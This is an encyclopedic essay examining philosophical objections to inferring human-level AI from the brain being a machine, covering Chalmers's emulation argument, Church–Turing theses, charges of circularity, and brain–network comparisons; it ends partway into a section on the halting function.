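# Skeptical arguments against inferring human-level AI from the brain being a machine

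## The argument from the brain to human-level AI

Human-level AI is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human across the range of human tasks. Many people expect it because they take the brain as proof that it can exist. The brain is an intelligent physical object that obeys physical laws, so another physical object could be intelligent too, including one that people build. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have disputed this inference since the middle of the twentieth century. Some deny that the brain is a machine of the relevant kind. Others accept that it is, but deny that much follows about what engineers will be able to build.

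Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later Safe Superintelligence, gave a very short version of the argument when he received an honorary doctorate from the University of Toronto in June 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, the university credited him with a central role in advancing the technology. He told the audience that AI would one day do everything people can do. In the extract that Shimabukuro (2025) published, he reasoned that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer should not do the same things. He called this the one-sentence summary of his case.

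Sutskever phrased this as a question, which left the burden of proof with the doubter. He also gave no reason to think that a digital computer can reproduce whatever the brain does. The argument needs one because computers differ in what they can do, as a pocket calculator and a laptop show, so a digital computer might not match the brain even if the brain is a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers had tried to supply such a reason fifteen years earlier.

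### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted to know whether machines far more intelligent than humans would follow once machines reached the human level, and so he needed an argument that they would reach it. He broke the argument into premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny, and at what cost. Slightly reworded, with names added for the premises, it runs:

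- Machine premise: the human brain is a machine.
- Emulation premise: before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
- Intelligence premise: if they emulate it, human-level AI will exist.
- Conclusion: absent defeaters, human-level AI will exist before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. He argues that every organ of the body appears to be one, including the brain. This definition is broad enough to include a kidney, whether or not it computes anything. Sutskever's premise that the brain is a computer is stronger, so Chalmers's premise could be true even if Sutskever's were false.

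An emulation is a simulation that copies a system's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate behavior. Chalmers gives two arguments that people will be able to emulate the brain. The first is a deduction. A simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics would emulate the machine, so the brain can in principle be emulated. The second is an extrapolation. Scientists have gradually come to understand biological machines better and to simulate more of them, and Chalmers sees no limit to that progress. Even if the deduction is sound, it gives no reason to think that anyone will ever have the necessary data or computing power. Only the extrapolation bears on what people will actually be able to do, and it assumes that the trend will continue. Chalmers makes the prediction safer by defining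 "before long" as within centuries.

The intelligence premise is close to true by definition. An emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behavior, so the premise holds if behaving like an intelligent human is enough for being intelligent. Chalmers stipulates that it is for the purposes of the argument. He measures intelligence wholly by behavior and dispositions to behave, and counts only a system's physical outputs as behavior. A system that answers questions, proves theorems and makes plans as well as a person does is then as intelligent as a person, whatever goes on inside it. His reason is practical, since systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He also believes, on separate grounds, that a copy of the brain's computational structure would have an inner mental life, but the argument does not depend on this.

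The stipulation leaves open whether the resulting system would understand or experience anything, which is what some readers most want to know. It also makes the argument depend heavily on what "approximate" means, since an emulation could get a person's conduct broadly right and still lose the fine differences that separate a good proof from a bad one.

By "defeaters", Chalmers means anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research would qualify. He does not count everything that might keep AI from arriving, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. The premises include no estimate of how likely defeaters are, but the likelihood of the outcome depends on it, as Prinz (2013) pointed out in a reply to Chalmers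 about the later step to superintelligence.

The argument matters even if nobody ever builds a brain emulation. Chalmers uses emulation to show that there is at least one possible route to human-level AI, and he names others, including machine learning, artificial evolution and writing the program by hand (the only one he thought unlikely to succeed). The systems Sutskever had in mind come from machine learning. If emulation turned out to be unworkable, the other routes might still succeed, but the argument would no longer give a reason to think so.

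### Possible, feasible, expected

People draw three different conclusions from the brain's example, often without noticing when they switch between them. The first is that human-level AI is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or logic rules it out. The second is that it is feasible in practice, meaning that people could obtain the knowledge, computing power, energy and money it would take. The third is that one should expect it by some date.

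A method that works in principle can be useless in practice. Logicians have a mechanical test, the truth table, for whether a formula of elementary logic is true in all circumstances. It lists every combination of true and false for the simple statements in the formula. A formula with *n* statements needs 2ⁿ rows, which is 8 rows for three statements, about a million for twenty, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A clerk with unlimited time and paper could test any formula this way, but the table for a formula with many statements is too long to write out.

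*Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, Fabiano's wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, summarizes the argument as follows: since whole brain emulation seems feasible, human-level AI must also be feasible. This moves from "seems" to "must" and assumes the hard part, that emulation is feasible. Sutskever went further by suggesting a timeline. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that he spoke of three, five, maybe ten years, while allowing that this was uncertain. The sentence about biological computers gives no basis for any number of years.

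Past forecasts support this. Chalmers lists several predictions of when machines would match or surpass humans. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge put greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2030. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. These dates differ because the forecasters made different assumptions about hardware, software and neuroscience, which the brain's being a machine does not settle. Chalmers also conceded that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the failure of earlier predictions, many of them reasonable at the time, ought to change one's expectations.

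### Turing machines and the two Church–Turing theses

Several of the objections depend on what computers can and cannot do. The standard reference point is the Turing machine, an abstract device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the device as having an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and a finite table of instructions determines its next step from its current state and the symbol under the scanner. It can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right, and it may change state as it does so.

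Four instructions are enough for a machine that finds out whether a row of strokes is even or odd in number:

| State | Cell under scanner | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | stroke | move right | Odd |
| Odd | stroke | move right | Even |
| Even | blank | write "E" | Stop |
| Odd | blank | write "O" | Stop |

If the machine starts in the state Even on the leftmost of three strokes, it moves right three times, changing to Odd, then Even, then Odd again. It then reaches a blank, writes "O" and stops. It gives the right answer for a row of any length, and its only memory is its current state.

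Turing proved that a single universal machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if someone writes that machine's table, in code, on the universal machine's tape. A personal computer is universal in this sense until it runs out of memory. But most functions on the whole numbers cannot be computed by any Turing machine, even a universal one, because there are more such functions than possible tables of instructions.

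The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by a mechanical procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a mechanical procedure as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps, and that a human could carry out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and the thesis concerns what such a person can work out by rote. The evidence for it is strong, in part because Turing, the logician Alonzo Church and others defined mechanical calculation in very different ways and all arrived at the same class of functions.

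That agreement is about human calculation. It does not show that a Turing machine can do everything that another kind of machine, or a brain, can do, though writers on AI have often cited it as if it did.

The emulation argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the stronger and separate claim that a universal computer can simulate every physical system. Support for this thesis has to come from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes two readings of it. In the strict sense, one digital machine simulates another by computing the same function, and if computers could simulate everything in that sense, everything in the universe would be a digital computer. In the looser sense, a computer simulates a system when its output approximately describes how the system develops, as a weather model describes the weather. Chalmers needs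 only the looser sense, but how closely a computer can approximate a system depends on the system's dynamics, how much researchers know about it, and the available time and memory. The brain's case therefore needs its own argument.

The same encyclopedia entry describes a more modest physical thesis, that a Turing machine can compute any function that a usable physical device can compute. There are good reasons to believe it, since every computing device that anyone has built fits it. But it gives Chalmers's argument little support, because it covers only devices that people could use to compute, and the premise that the brain is a machine does not imply that the brain is such a device.

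### Varieties of computationalism

Computationalism is the view that the mind is a computing system, or that thinking is a kind of computation. Sutskever's "biological computer" is a popular form of it. How strong a claim this is depends on what counts as computation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes readings ranging from any sort of information processing to digital computation of the kind Turing described.

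Classical computationalists hold that reasoning, decision-making and other core mental processes are literally computations, much like those of a Turing machine. They prefer "computing system" to "computer" because "computer" suggests something programmable, and most Turing machines are not. They accept that the mind may differ from a Turing machine by having finite memory, parallel operations and some randomness.

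The neural-network version, also called connectionism, models the mind as a web of simple nodes. Each node multiplies each incoming signal by a numerical weight, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs approach the desired ones. ChatGPT uses a network of this general type. Connectionism overlaps with the classical view, since a digital computer can run a neural network and a neural network can carry out Turing-style computation, though connectionists often present the two views as rivals.

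Mechanistic computationalists hold that a physical object is a computing system when its parts have the function of manipulating some physical property according to a rule that does not depend on the material. Colombo (2026) applies this account to the brain in *Computational Theory of Mind*, saying that if the brain computes, one of its biological functions is to manipulate properties of nerve impulses, such as their rate or timing, according to algorithms. Silicon chips with the right organization could perform the same computation.

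If that is what thinking is, Sutskever's argument has most of the step it was missing. It lacks the rest because the mechanistic account also includes analog computation, which works on continuous quantities. A digital machine would have to approximate a brain that computed this way, and the questions about simulation would arise again.

Chalmers's argument does not depend on any of these views. Meteorologists simulate hurricanes without supposing that hurricanes compute, and his argument implies that neuroscientists could do the same with brains. One objection is that "the brain computes" is an empty claim, because almost any object can be described as computing something. It therefore challenges Sutskever's sentence but not the premise that the brain is a machine.

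### Where the objections strike

Chalmers sorts his opponents by the premise they deny. Some deny the premise that the brain is a machine, holding that it is something more. He includes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematics, that humans surpass any machine. Dualists who think a nonphysical mind steers the brain also reject this premise. Chalmers thinks the evidence favors a mechanical brain, but he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

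The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose challenged the emulation premise by arguing that no computational machine can ever emulate human thought. Chalmers replies to them, and to Lucas, that his argument does not require the artificial system to be a computer. If the brain uses some quantum process that no algorithm captures, engineers might build a device that uses it too. This reply is fair, but it changes the argument. The emulation premise rested on the claim that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes. If Penrose is right, the argument must rely instead on the hope of building a second object with the same special physics. Sutskever cannot give this reply, because his claim is about digital computers.

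The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accept, at least for the sake of argument, that someone might emulate a brain, but they deny that the emulation would thereby have a mind or be intelligent. Their objection targets the intelligence premise, and it does not apply if intelligence is defined by behavior. Fabiano describes the role of consciousness as perhaps the most debated point in the argument. The behavioral definition addresses only part of that debate. If humans needed consciousness to behave intelligently, and no simulation could supply it, the simulation would fail to reproduce the behavior, which would undermine the emulation premise.

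Two other kinds of objection do not fit Chalmers's classification. One is that the argument is circular, meaning that it has a premise nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. Critics suspect that "the brain is a machine" is such a premise for anyone who doubts that machines can think. This objection concerns the reasons for believing a premise, so it could succeed even if every premise were true.

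The other objection is practical cost. A critic can grant that the brain is a machine, that a computer could in principle simulate it and that the simulation would be intelligent, and still doubt that people will ever be able to pay for the measurements and computing power involved. Such a critic disputes the phrase "will have the capacity" in the emulation premise. Chalmers came close to this objection in a footnote. He wrote that resource limitations might count either as unfavorable circumstances (defeaters) or as a lack of capacity, and that the choice would not matter much for his purposes. It matters a great deal for the cost objection. If a shortage of resources is a defeater, the conclusion stays true even if human-level AI is forever too expensive to build, so it predicts very little. If a shortage means that people lack the capacity, the emulation premise is false when the expense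 is always too great, and anyone who relies on the premise has to show that people will be able to afford emulation.

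## Whether the argument is circular

Critics who call the argument from the brain circular often have some other fault in mind. An argument is invalid when its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. "If it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it has rained" is invalid, because a street cleaner may have wet the street. An argument is circular when it has a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. A man argues in a circle if he offers his brother's word as proof of his own honesty, and his own word as proof of his brother's. Circular arguments are usually valid, since a conclusion that is already among the premises cannot be false while they are true. A valid argument that isn't circular can still have a premise that people dispute.

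An invalid argument needs another premise, a circular one needs support that does not depend on its conclusion, and a disputed premise needs better evidence. Chalmers's emulation argument is valid, as long as "defeaters" covers anything that might stop people from using a capacity they have. A critic therefore has to show that the argument is circular or dispute one of its premises.

### Hill's charge against Eliasmith

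One explicit charge of circularity concerns a forecast by the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), he predicted that people would build convincing artificial minds within fifty years. He relied on a version of the argument from the brain, reasoning that if people work out how brains function and build hardware that functions the same way, a mind will result.

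Eliasmith pointed to progress in theory, hardware and funding. His group had built Spaun, then the largest functional brain model, which performed eight perceptual, motor and cognitive tasks. Spaun's main limitation was the speed of computers, so he thought the theory was more advanced than the hardware. Engineers were developing neuromorphic chips, which process information in a way modeled on neurons, and he assumed that the number of neurons these chips could simulate would double every eighteen months, or increase about tenfold every five years. The European Union had also committed a billion euros to its Human Brain Project, and the United States had announced a similar effort. Eliasmith declined to define a mind because he expected people to recognize one when they met it.

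Daniela Hill, in *Future Games*, a commentary published alongside the forecast, charged that this reasoning, read as a formal argument, was a *petitio principii*, the traditional name for a circular argument. She took the term to mean that the conclusion is identical with at least one implicit premise. Her reconstruction uses three statements:

- T: people have developed sophisticated technology.
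- B: people have developed biologically inspired hardware.
- M: people can build brain-like models and put them into artificial agents.

With an arrow for "if ... then", the argument runs:

- Premise: not (T → M). Technology alone does not give people brain-like models.
- Premise: M → (T and B). Brain-like models require both technology and biologically inspired hardware.
- Conclusion: (T and B) → M. The two together are enough.

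In elementary logic, an "if ... then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Suppose that T and B are true and M is false:

| Statement | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| not (T → M) | true | T is true and M is false, so T → M is false |
| M → (T and B) | true | M is false |
| (T and B) → M | false | T and B are true and M is false |

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. It is not circular by Hill's own definition, because the conclusion is not identical with either premise but is the converse of the premise M → (T and B). Anyone who overlooks the reversal will think the argument assumes its conclusion, which may be how the charge of circularity arose. Hill also calls the reconstruction invalid and says the mistake comes from confusing necessary with sufficient conditions. For example, fuel and oxygen are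 necessary for a fire, but a woodpile in the open air has both and does not burn.

The formula also makes Eliasmith's argument look worse than Hill seems to have intended. In elementary logic, "not (T → M)" is true only if T is true and M is false. If B is also true, that premise makes the conclusion false, so it contradicts Eliasmith's own forecast as soon as the hardware arrives. Hill probably meant only that technology does not guarantee brain-like models. On that reading the argument is still invalid, but the premise no longer contradicts the forecast.

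She called the argument only "virtually" Eliasmith's and noted that he had described his own predictions as "likely wrong".

In *Mind Games*, Eliasmith replied that the argument Hill had written out was not circular but a non sequitur, an argument whose conclusion has no logical connection to its premises. He admitted that this was just as embarrassing, and offered a version in a valid form, *modus ponens* ("if X then Y; X; therefore Y"). The first premise is that if people have a good theory and the technology to implement it, they can build an agent with a mind. The second is that the theory is already good and improving, and the technology will arrive within fifty years. The conclusion is that people will be able to build such an agent within fifty years.

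This argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. Hill doubts that theory and technology would be enough to build a mind. She expects them to produce agents that learn and remember long before they produce agents with emotions or a first-person perspective, and she thinks nobody has a convincing criterion for having a mind. Her doubt is hard to assess because "good theory" is vague. If it means a theory good enough to build a mind from, the "if ... then" premise is true by definition, but it is unclear whether anyone has such a theory. Eliasmith conceded in his forecast that some of the necessary methods were probably still missing. If "good" means only that the theory explains a lot of brain data, Eliasmith can fairly claim to have one, but it may not be enough to build a mind.

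Eliasmith's more important reply was that his forecast shouldn't be judged by deductive logic. He had listed considerations that made the conclusion likely, and he compared them to inferences to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. A doctor reasons this way when diagnosing measles from a rash and a fever. As Eliasmith said, all such inferences are technically fallacious, because the hypothesis could be false even with the same evidence.

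He was right that a forecast should not have to meet the standard of a proof. His description fits the claim that brain theory is good, since a good theory would explain why its models match recordings from real neurons. It fits the forecast less well, because artificial minds in 2065 would not explain anything about the chips of 2015. The forecast is an extrapolation that depends on whether the trends in hardware and funding last and whether more simulated neurons bring more ability.

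### Intelligent by definition

A critic can call it circular to claim that a machine like the brain would be intelligent, because being intelligent is one of the ways in which the machine would have to be like the brain. The claim would then mean only that an intelligent machine would be intelligent.

Chalmers's intelligence premise, that emulating the brain would give human-level AI, invites the charge of circularity because he defines both emulation and intelligence in terms of behavior. The premise then amounts to the claim that if people build a machine that behaves roughly as a human does, there will be a machine that behaves roughly as intelligently as a human, which nobody who accepts the definitions can deny.

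That does not make the argument circular, since a good argument can include a premise that is true by definition. For example, anyone who visits every capital in Europe visits Paris, so if Anna is going to visit every capital in Europe, she will visit Paris. The only open question is whether she will make the trip. Likewise, Chalmers's argument still needs support for the emulation premise, that people will be able to emulate the brain.

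With its definitions written out, the emulation premise is that people will be able to build something that behaves about as intelligently as a human, which is very nearly the conclusion. The argument would be circular if the only reason to believe this premise were a prior belief in human-level AI. Chalmers's two arguments for the premise, the deduction from physics and the extrapolation from past progress, may be too weak, but one can accept them without already believing that human-level AI is coming.

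A subtler mistake is to change the meaning of "emulate" between premises. One can define an emulation by what it copies, such as every neuron and every connection between neurons, or by its result, so that only something that behaves like the original counts.

| Meaning of "emulate" | Will people be able to do it? | Would the result be intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy certain parts, such as neurons and their connections | Engineers can estimate the work involved | Uncertain, since the copy may omit something that matters |
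| Reproduce the original's behavior | Uncertain, since nobody knows how much detail is enough | Yes, by definition |

Each premise looks stronger than it is if someone uses "emulation" to mean copying the brain's parts when arguing that it is feasible, but reproducing the brain's behavior when arguing that the result would be intelligent. Chalmers avoids this by requiring both a copy of the internal processes and the right behavior. His emulation premise therefore requires people to discover which details matter, measure them in a brain and run the simulation.

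Copying everything in the brain would not solve the problem, because the detail that makes a simulation more certain to be intelligent also makes it less likely that anyone could run it. Noah Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, accepts that a fine enough simulation of the brain's physics would behave intelligently, but points out that simulating every atom would take far more computing power than anyone could realistically have.

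The phrase "absent defeaters" has drawn a similar complaint. In a 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking about a talk by Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote that without an account of what the defeaters were, the argument amounted to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". His objection is that a conclusion is empty if it makes an exception for everything that might refute it. This fits the answer Pigliucci says Chalmers gave at the talk, that defeaters included anything humans or nature could do to obstruct the development of AI. It fits the published argument less well, because there Chalmers defined defeaters more narrowly to keep the conclusion from being trivial.

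### A comparison that runs both ways

Sutskever's remark that the brain is "a biological computer" may be circular in another way. Early computer designers borrowed ideas from a model of neurons, and scientists later described the brain as a computer. If brains and computers seem alike because each has been described in terms of the other, the likeness is not a discovery about brains.

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an idealized neuron that either fires or does not, and showed that networks of such neurons can carry out logical operations. Two years later the mathematician John von Neumann drew on their idealized neurons in a report on the design of an electronic computer. Popular writers went much further and described computers as thinking. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, mention titles from the 1940s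 such as "It Thinks With Electrons" and "Giant Brains or Machines That Think".

Baria and Cross note that people use the comparison between brains and computers in both directions. A neuroscientist might explain the retina by likening it to a camera's image sensor, and an engineer might explain a computer's random access memory by likening it to human working memory. Reversing a metaphor normally changes its meaning. "Love is a journey" describes love, while "a journey is love" would be a strange remark about travel. With brains and computers, Baria and Cross argue, the two meanings get mixed up, and both become so familiar that people forget they are metaphors. Their main worry is that this leads the public to trust AI too much. They do not try to settle whether the brain really is a computer.

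McCulloch and Pitts based their model on the neuron's on-off firing and ignored most of what else happens in a real neuron. Any machine with on-off elements will therefore resemble their model. It would be circular to cite that resemblance as evidence that real neurons are on-off elements, because McCulloch and Pitts assumed this when they drew up the model. Only observations of real neurons could show that they work this way.

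Still, where an idea came from does not decide whether it is true. People had built pumps long before physiologists called the heart a pump, and measurements of the pressure it produces and the blood it moves show that the physiologists were right. Corey Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, wants the same kind of evidence for the brain. He takes seriously the view that brains literally compute, because people can make a computing system out of virtually anything, but he argues that without empirical criteria for what counts as a computing system, whether the brain is one is a matter of perspective. He looks for those criteria in real computers, both analog and digital. If the criteria come from computers and the evidence that the brain meets them comes from experiments on brains, the argument is not circular.

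In *Brains as computers*, Romain Brette (2022) doubts that neuroscientists usually argue so carefully. He defines a computer as a programmable machine, and so asks what the brain's program is and who writes it. As a dualist, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could answer that the mind programs the brain. People who reject dualism may say that evolution programs the brain, or that the brain programs itself by learning, but Brette regards both as metaphors. He observes that neuroscientists mostly borrow computer terms without making an explicit comparison. If so, their talk of neurons "encoding" and "processing" is not evidence that a digital computer could do the same work.

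All this weakens Sutskever's sentence more than Chalmers's argument, because the evidence that the brain is a machine in Chalmers's broad sense would be just as good if nobody had ever built a computer.

### Brain-like networks and network-like brains

Modern neuroscience has a more technical version of the same loop. Researchers often use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. In one common kind of study, they show a set of pictures to people in a brain scanner and feed the same pictures to a network trained to label images. For every pair of pictures, they calculate how differently a brain region responds to the two, and do the same for the network. They then check whether the two sets of differences are correlated. A high correlation means that the network tends to respond similarly to two pictures when the brain region does.

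*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, quotes a 2021 paper by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which reports that networks for recognizing objects predict responses at several stages of the visual system in macaques and humans. The predictions come close to the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get with such noisy measurements.

The circularity begins when people call a network brain-like because it predicts brain data, and then call the brain a network of that kind. This description makes it seem natural that networks should be able to do whatever brains do. But if their only reason for the description is that the network predicted the data, the description adds no evidence beyond that prediction.

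Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, used formal logic to examine what such predictions support. Let P stand for "the model correlates with human behavior or brain data" and Q for "the model does what humans do". They found that researchers often seem to argue that if P then Q, and P, therefore Q. The form is valid, but Guest and Martin think that "if P then Q" is false and that hardly anyone would defend it when asked directly. The reasonable claim is the reverse, "if Q then P", meaning that a model that does what humans do will correlate with human data. But inferring Q from that claim and P is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, like inferring that it rained because the street is wet.

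Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and tell the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. A person cannot learn how the clockwork operates by opening the digital clock. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the fact that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

They also noticed that researchers apply the rule selectively, counting successful predictions as evidence that networks are brain-like but treating failures only as reasons to improve the network. If the rule were true, a model that clearly did not do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Yet networks do clearly fail in this way. For example, researchers can make a network label an obvious panda as a gibbon by changing the photograph's pixels in ways that people cannot see. They usually conclude that the network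 needs better training or a better design, not that it is unlike a brain.

In the later paper, Guest and colleagues direct a further objection at people who believe the brain is a computer. They compare two historical attempts at copying. For centuries, Europeans tried to reproduce Chinese porcelain. They could judge each attempt by how closely it matched the original in properties such as whiteness and translucency, and every additional match was encouraging. The Soviet and Eastern European engineers who copied IBM's System/360 computers around 1970 needed machines that would run IBM's programs, but the insides did not have to match. One of their models, the ES-1040, had a combination of features that no single IBM model had.

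Guest and colleagues conclude that correlation is a good test for a substance but a misleading one for a computer. Two identical laptops can show completely different pixels, while a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, can play the same video on different hardware. In their view, a scientist who believes the mind is a computer but judges models by their correlation with brain data is treating the mind as a substance, like porcelain. This charge of inconsistency could be correct even if nobody had argued in a circle.

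The example of the identical laptops is weaker than it looks. Their screens differ because their users are doing different things, whereas neuroscientists show the brain and the network the same pictures. If two systems respond to thousands of identical inputs with similar internal patterns, they probably have more in common than two systems that only give the same answers. The Raspberry Pi is a better example because it shows that two systems can match at one level and differ at the level below.

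Defenders of the networks can also say that good prediction is evidence, though not proof. An observation supports a hypothesis when it would have been less likely if the hypothesis were false. A wet street, for example, makes it more likely that it has rained, especially in a town with few street cleaners. Guest and Martin accept the claim "if Q then P", which means that P is certain if Q is true. Observing P therefore raises the probability of Q unless P was certain anyway. Guest and Martin accept much of this defense. They agree that models need to correlate with the data and that data help to test and improve them, and they do not recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. They object to researchers who treat a correlation as conclusive.

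Evidence that a network works like the brain is weaker if a network that worked quite differently would have predicted the same data well. Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues applied this standard in a 2023 article, which Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses. They found remarkably weak evidence that networks learn to recognize objects in a similar way to humans, which many researchers suppose because networks are about as accurate as humans or better. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is not a severe test, since a network that relied on surface texture might do as well as one that relied on shape. Pictures of objects with the wrong texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, would be a better test because the two networks would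 give different answers.

A network that passed such tests would be good evidence about how the visual system sorts pictures but much weaker evidence about planning or reasoning, so the results from vision cannot establish that the whole brain is a network of the same kind.

### The charge of an untested axiom

In Topper's summary, Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had come to treat the computability of intelligence as an axiom rather than a hypothesis. When a project failed, he thought, they concluded that they needed new methods, never that the whole undertaking might be a mistake. Topper admits this described his own thinking well. He had never counted the failures of early AI as evidence against AI, because he assumed that the brain was a physical system and that a computer must therefore be able to simulate it.

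One of Topper's examples is Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat tried to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand, along with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Dreyfus objected that such a program takes longer to find the relevant facts as it acquires more facts, while people who know a lot about a subject find them more easily. Lenat recognized the slowdown and proposed to add knowledge about how to use the knowledge. Topper thought this was an attempt to solve the problem of too many facts by adding more.

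Dreyfus found circular reasoning in the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. Their working hypothesis was that people think by carrying out a program of elementary steps. They compared what a person said aloud while solving a problem with the steps their program took, and found a good match with some exceptions. Dreyfus argued that Newell and Simon could dismiss the exceptions as minor only if they already knew the hypothesis was true, but that their main evidence for it was the programs themselves.

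If Newell and Simon reasoned this way, their argument was circular, but they did not need to reason this way. A partial match is some evidence for the hypothesis, even if the exceptions count against it. Dreyfus's objection works against the claim that the programs had established how people think, but not against the claim that they gave the hypothesis some support.

Dreyfus also described Newell and Simon more favorably in an essay with his brother Stuart. The brothers say that the two men took an old philosophical idea, that the mind represents the world through simple elements and the logical relations between them, and turned it into "an empirical claim" on which they based a research program. An empirical claim can turn out to be false, so at least the official statement of the hypothesis was not an axiom. Seymour Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of bad reasoning in turn, in an MIT memo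 titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. One section discusses which parts of Dreyfus's position were empirical and which were a priori, meaning independent of experience.

The same question helps with the claim that intelligence is computable. "Some possible program would be intelligent" is a claim that something exists, so a failed program cannot refute it, and researchers who say so are not being stubborn. But failure can refute a prediction such as "Programs of this type will reach the human level within twenty years." That the brain is physical may support the first claim, but it is no reason to keep believing the second after twenty years of poor results.

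Failures should also lower belief that human-level AI is feasible, though more gradually, because each failed approach leaves fewer promising ones to try. By the same reasoning, successes should raise that belief. Topper suggests that the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may be a reason to view the feasibility of human-level AI favorably again. Critics who treated the failures of early AI as evidence against its feasibility cannot consistently ignore later successes.

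### Whom the machine premise can persuade

Whether the machine premise begs the question against someone who doubts that machines can think depends on what "machine" means. If it means a system of law-governed parts, the premise is not circular, because a person can accept it and still doubt that anyone will ever build an intelligent machine. The evidence for it comes from biology and medicine. Nerve cells follow the same chemistry as other cells, and drugs and injuries affect thought in fairly regular ways. If "machine" instead means something engineers can design and build, the premise already includes much of what the doubter denies, and using it against him would be circular.

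Even in the broad sense, the premise may not change many minds. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that human-level AI is feasible and that it is not, and then learns for certain that the brain is a physical mechanism. Assume that the brain is sure to be one if human-level AI is feasible. Let *d* be the probability that this person would give to the brain's being a physical mechanism if human-level AI were not feasible. Her new degree of belief in feasible human-level AI is then:

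0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *d*) = 1 / (1 + *d*)

| *d* | Earlier belief that the brain is a physical mechanism | New belief that human-level AI is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

A person with a *d* of 0.9 thinks that if human-level AI is out of reach, the reason is probably its cost or complexity. Learning that the brain is physical raises her probability that human-level AI is feasible only from 0.50 to 0.53. A person with a *d* of 0.5 has much more doubt about physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and her probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Both figures assume that the brain is certain to be physical if human-level AI is feasible. If that were less than certain, both increases would be smaller.

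The premise therefore changes the estimates of people who doubted physicalism and hardly anyone else's. Someone who was already certain of physicalism has a *d* of 1, and her estimate stays at 0.50 because it already took the brain's physical nature into account.

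## Whether everything a physical brain does can be computed

A physicalist who concludes that a computer could do what a brain does must also assume that some program can reproduce the behavior of any physical system, or at least of a brain. Nobody yet knows whether this is true of every physical system. Turing did not prove it in 1936, although writers on AI and the mind have often assumed that he did.

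### The Church–Turing fallacy

In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results guarantee that a standard digital computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". If so, a computer could match any brain that follows rules. Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church–Turing thesis, replies that Turing's results imply the opposite.

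His counterexample is the halting function. With the Turing machines numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the function has the value 1 for each number whose machine eventually stops and 0 for each number whose machine runs forever. Every number has a value, but no Turing machine can compute them all. Running a machine that stops will eventually show that it does, but running a machine can't show that it never stops, because it may still stop later.

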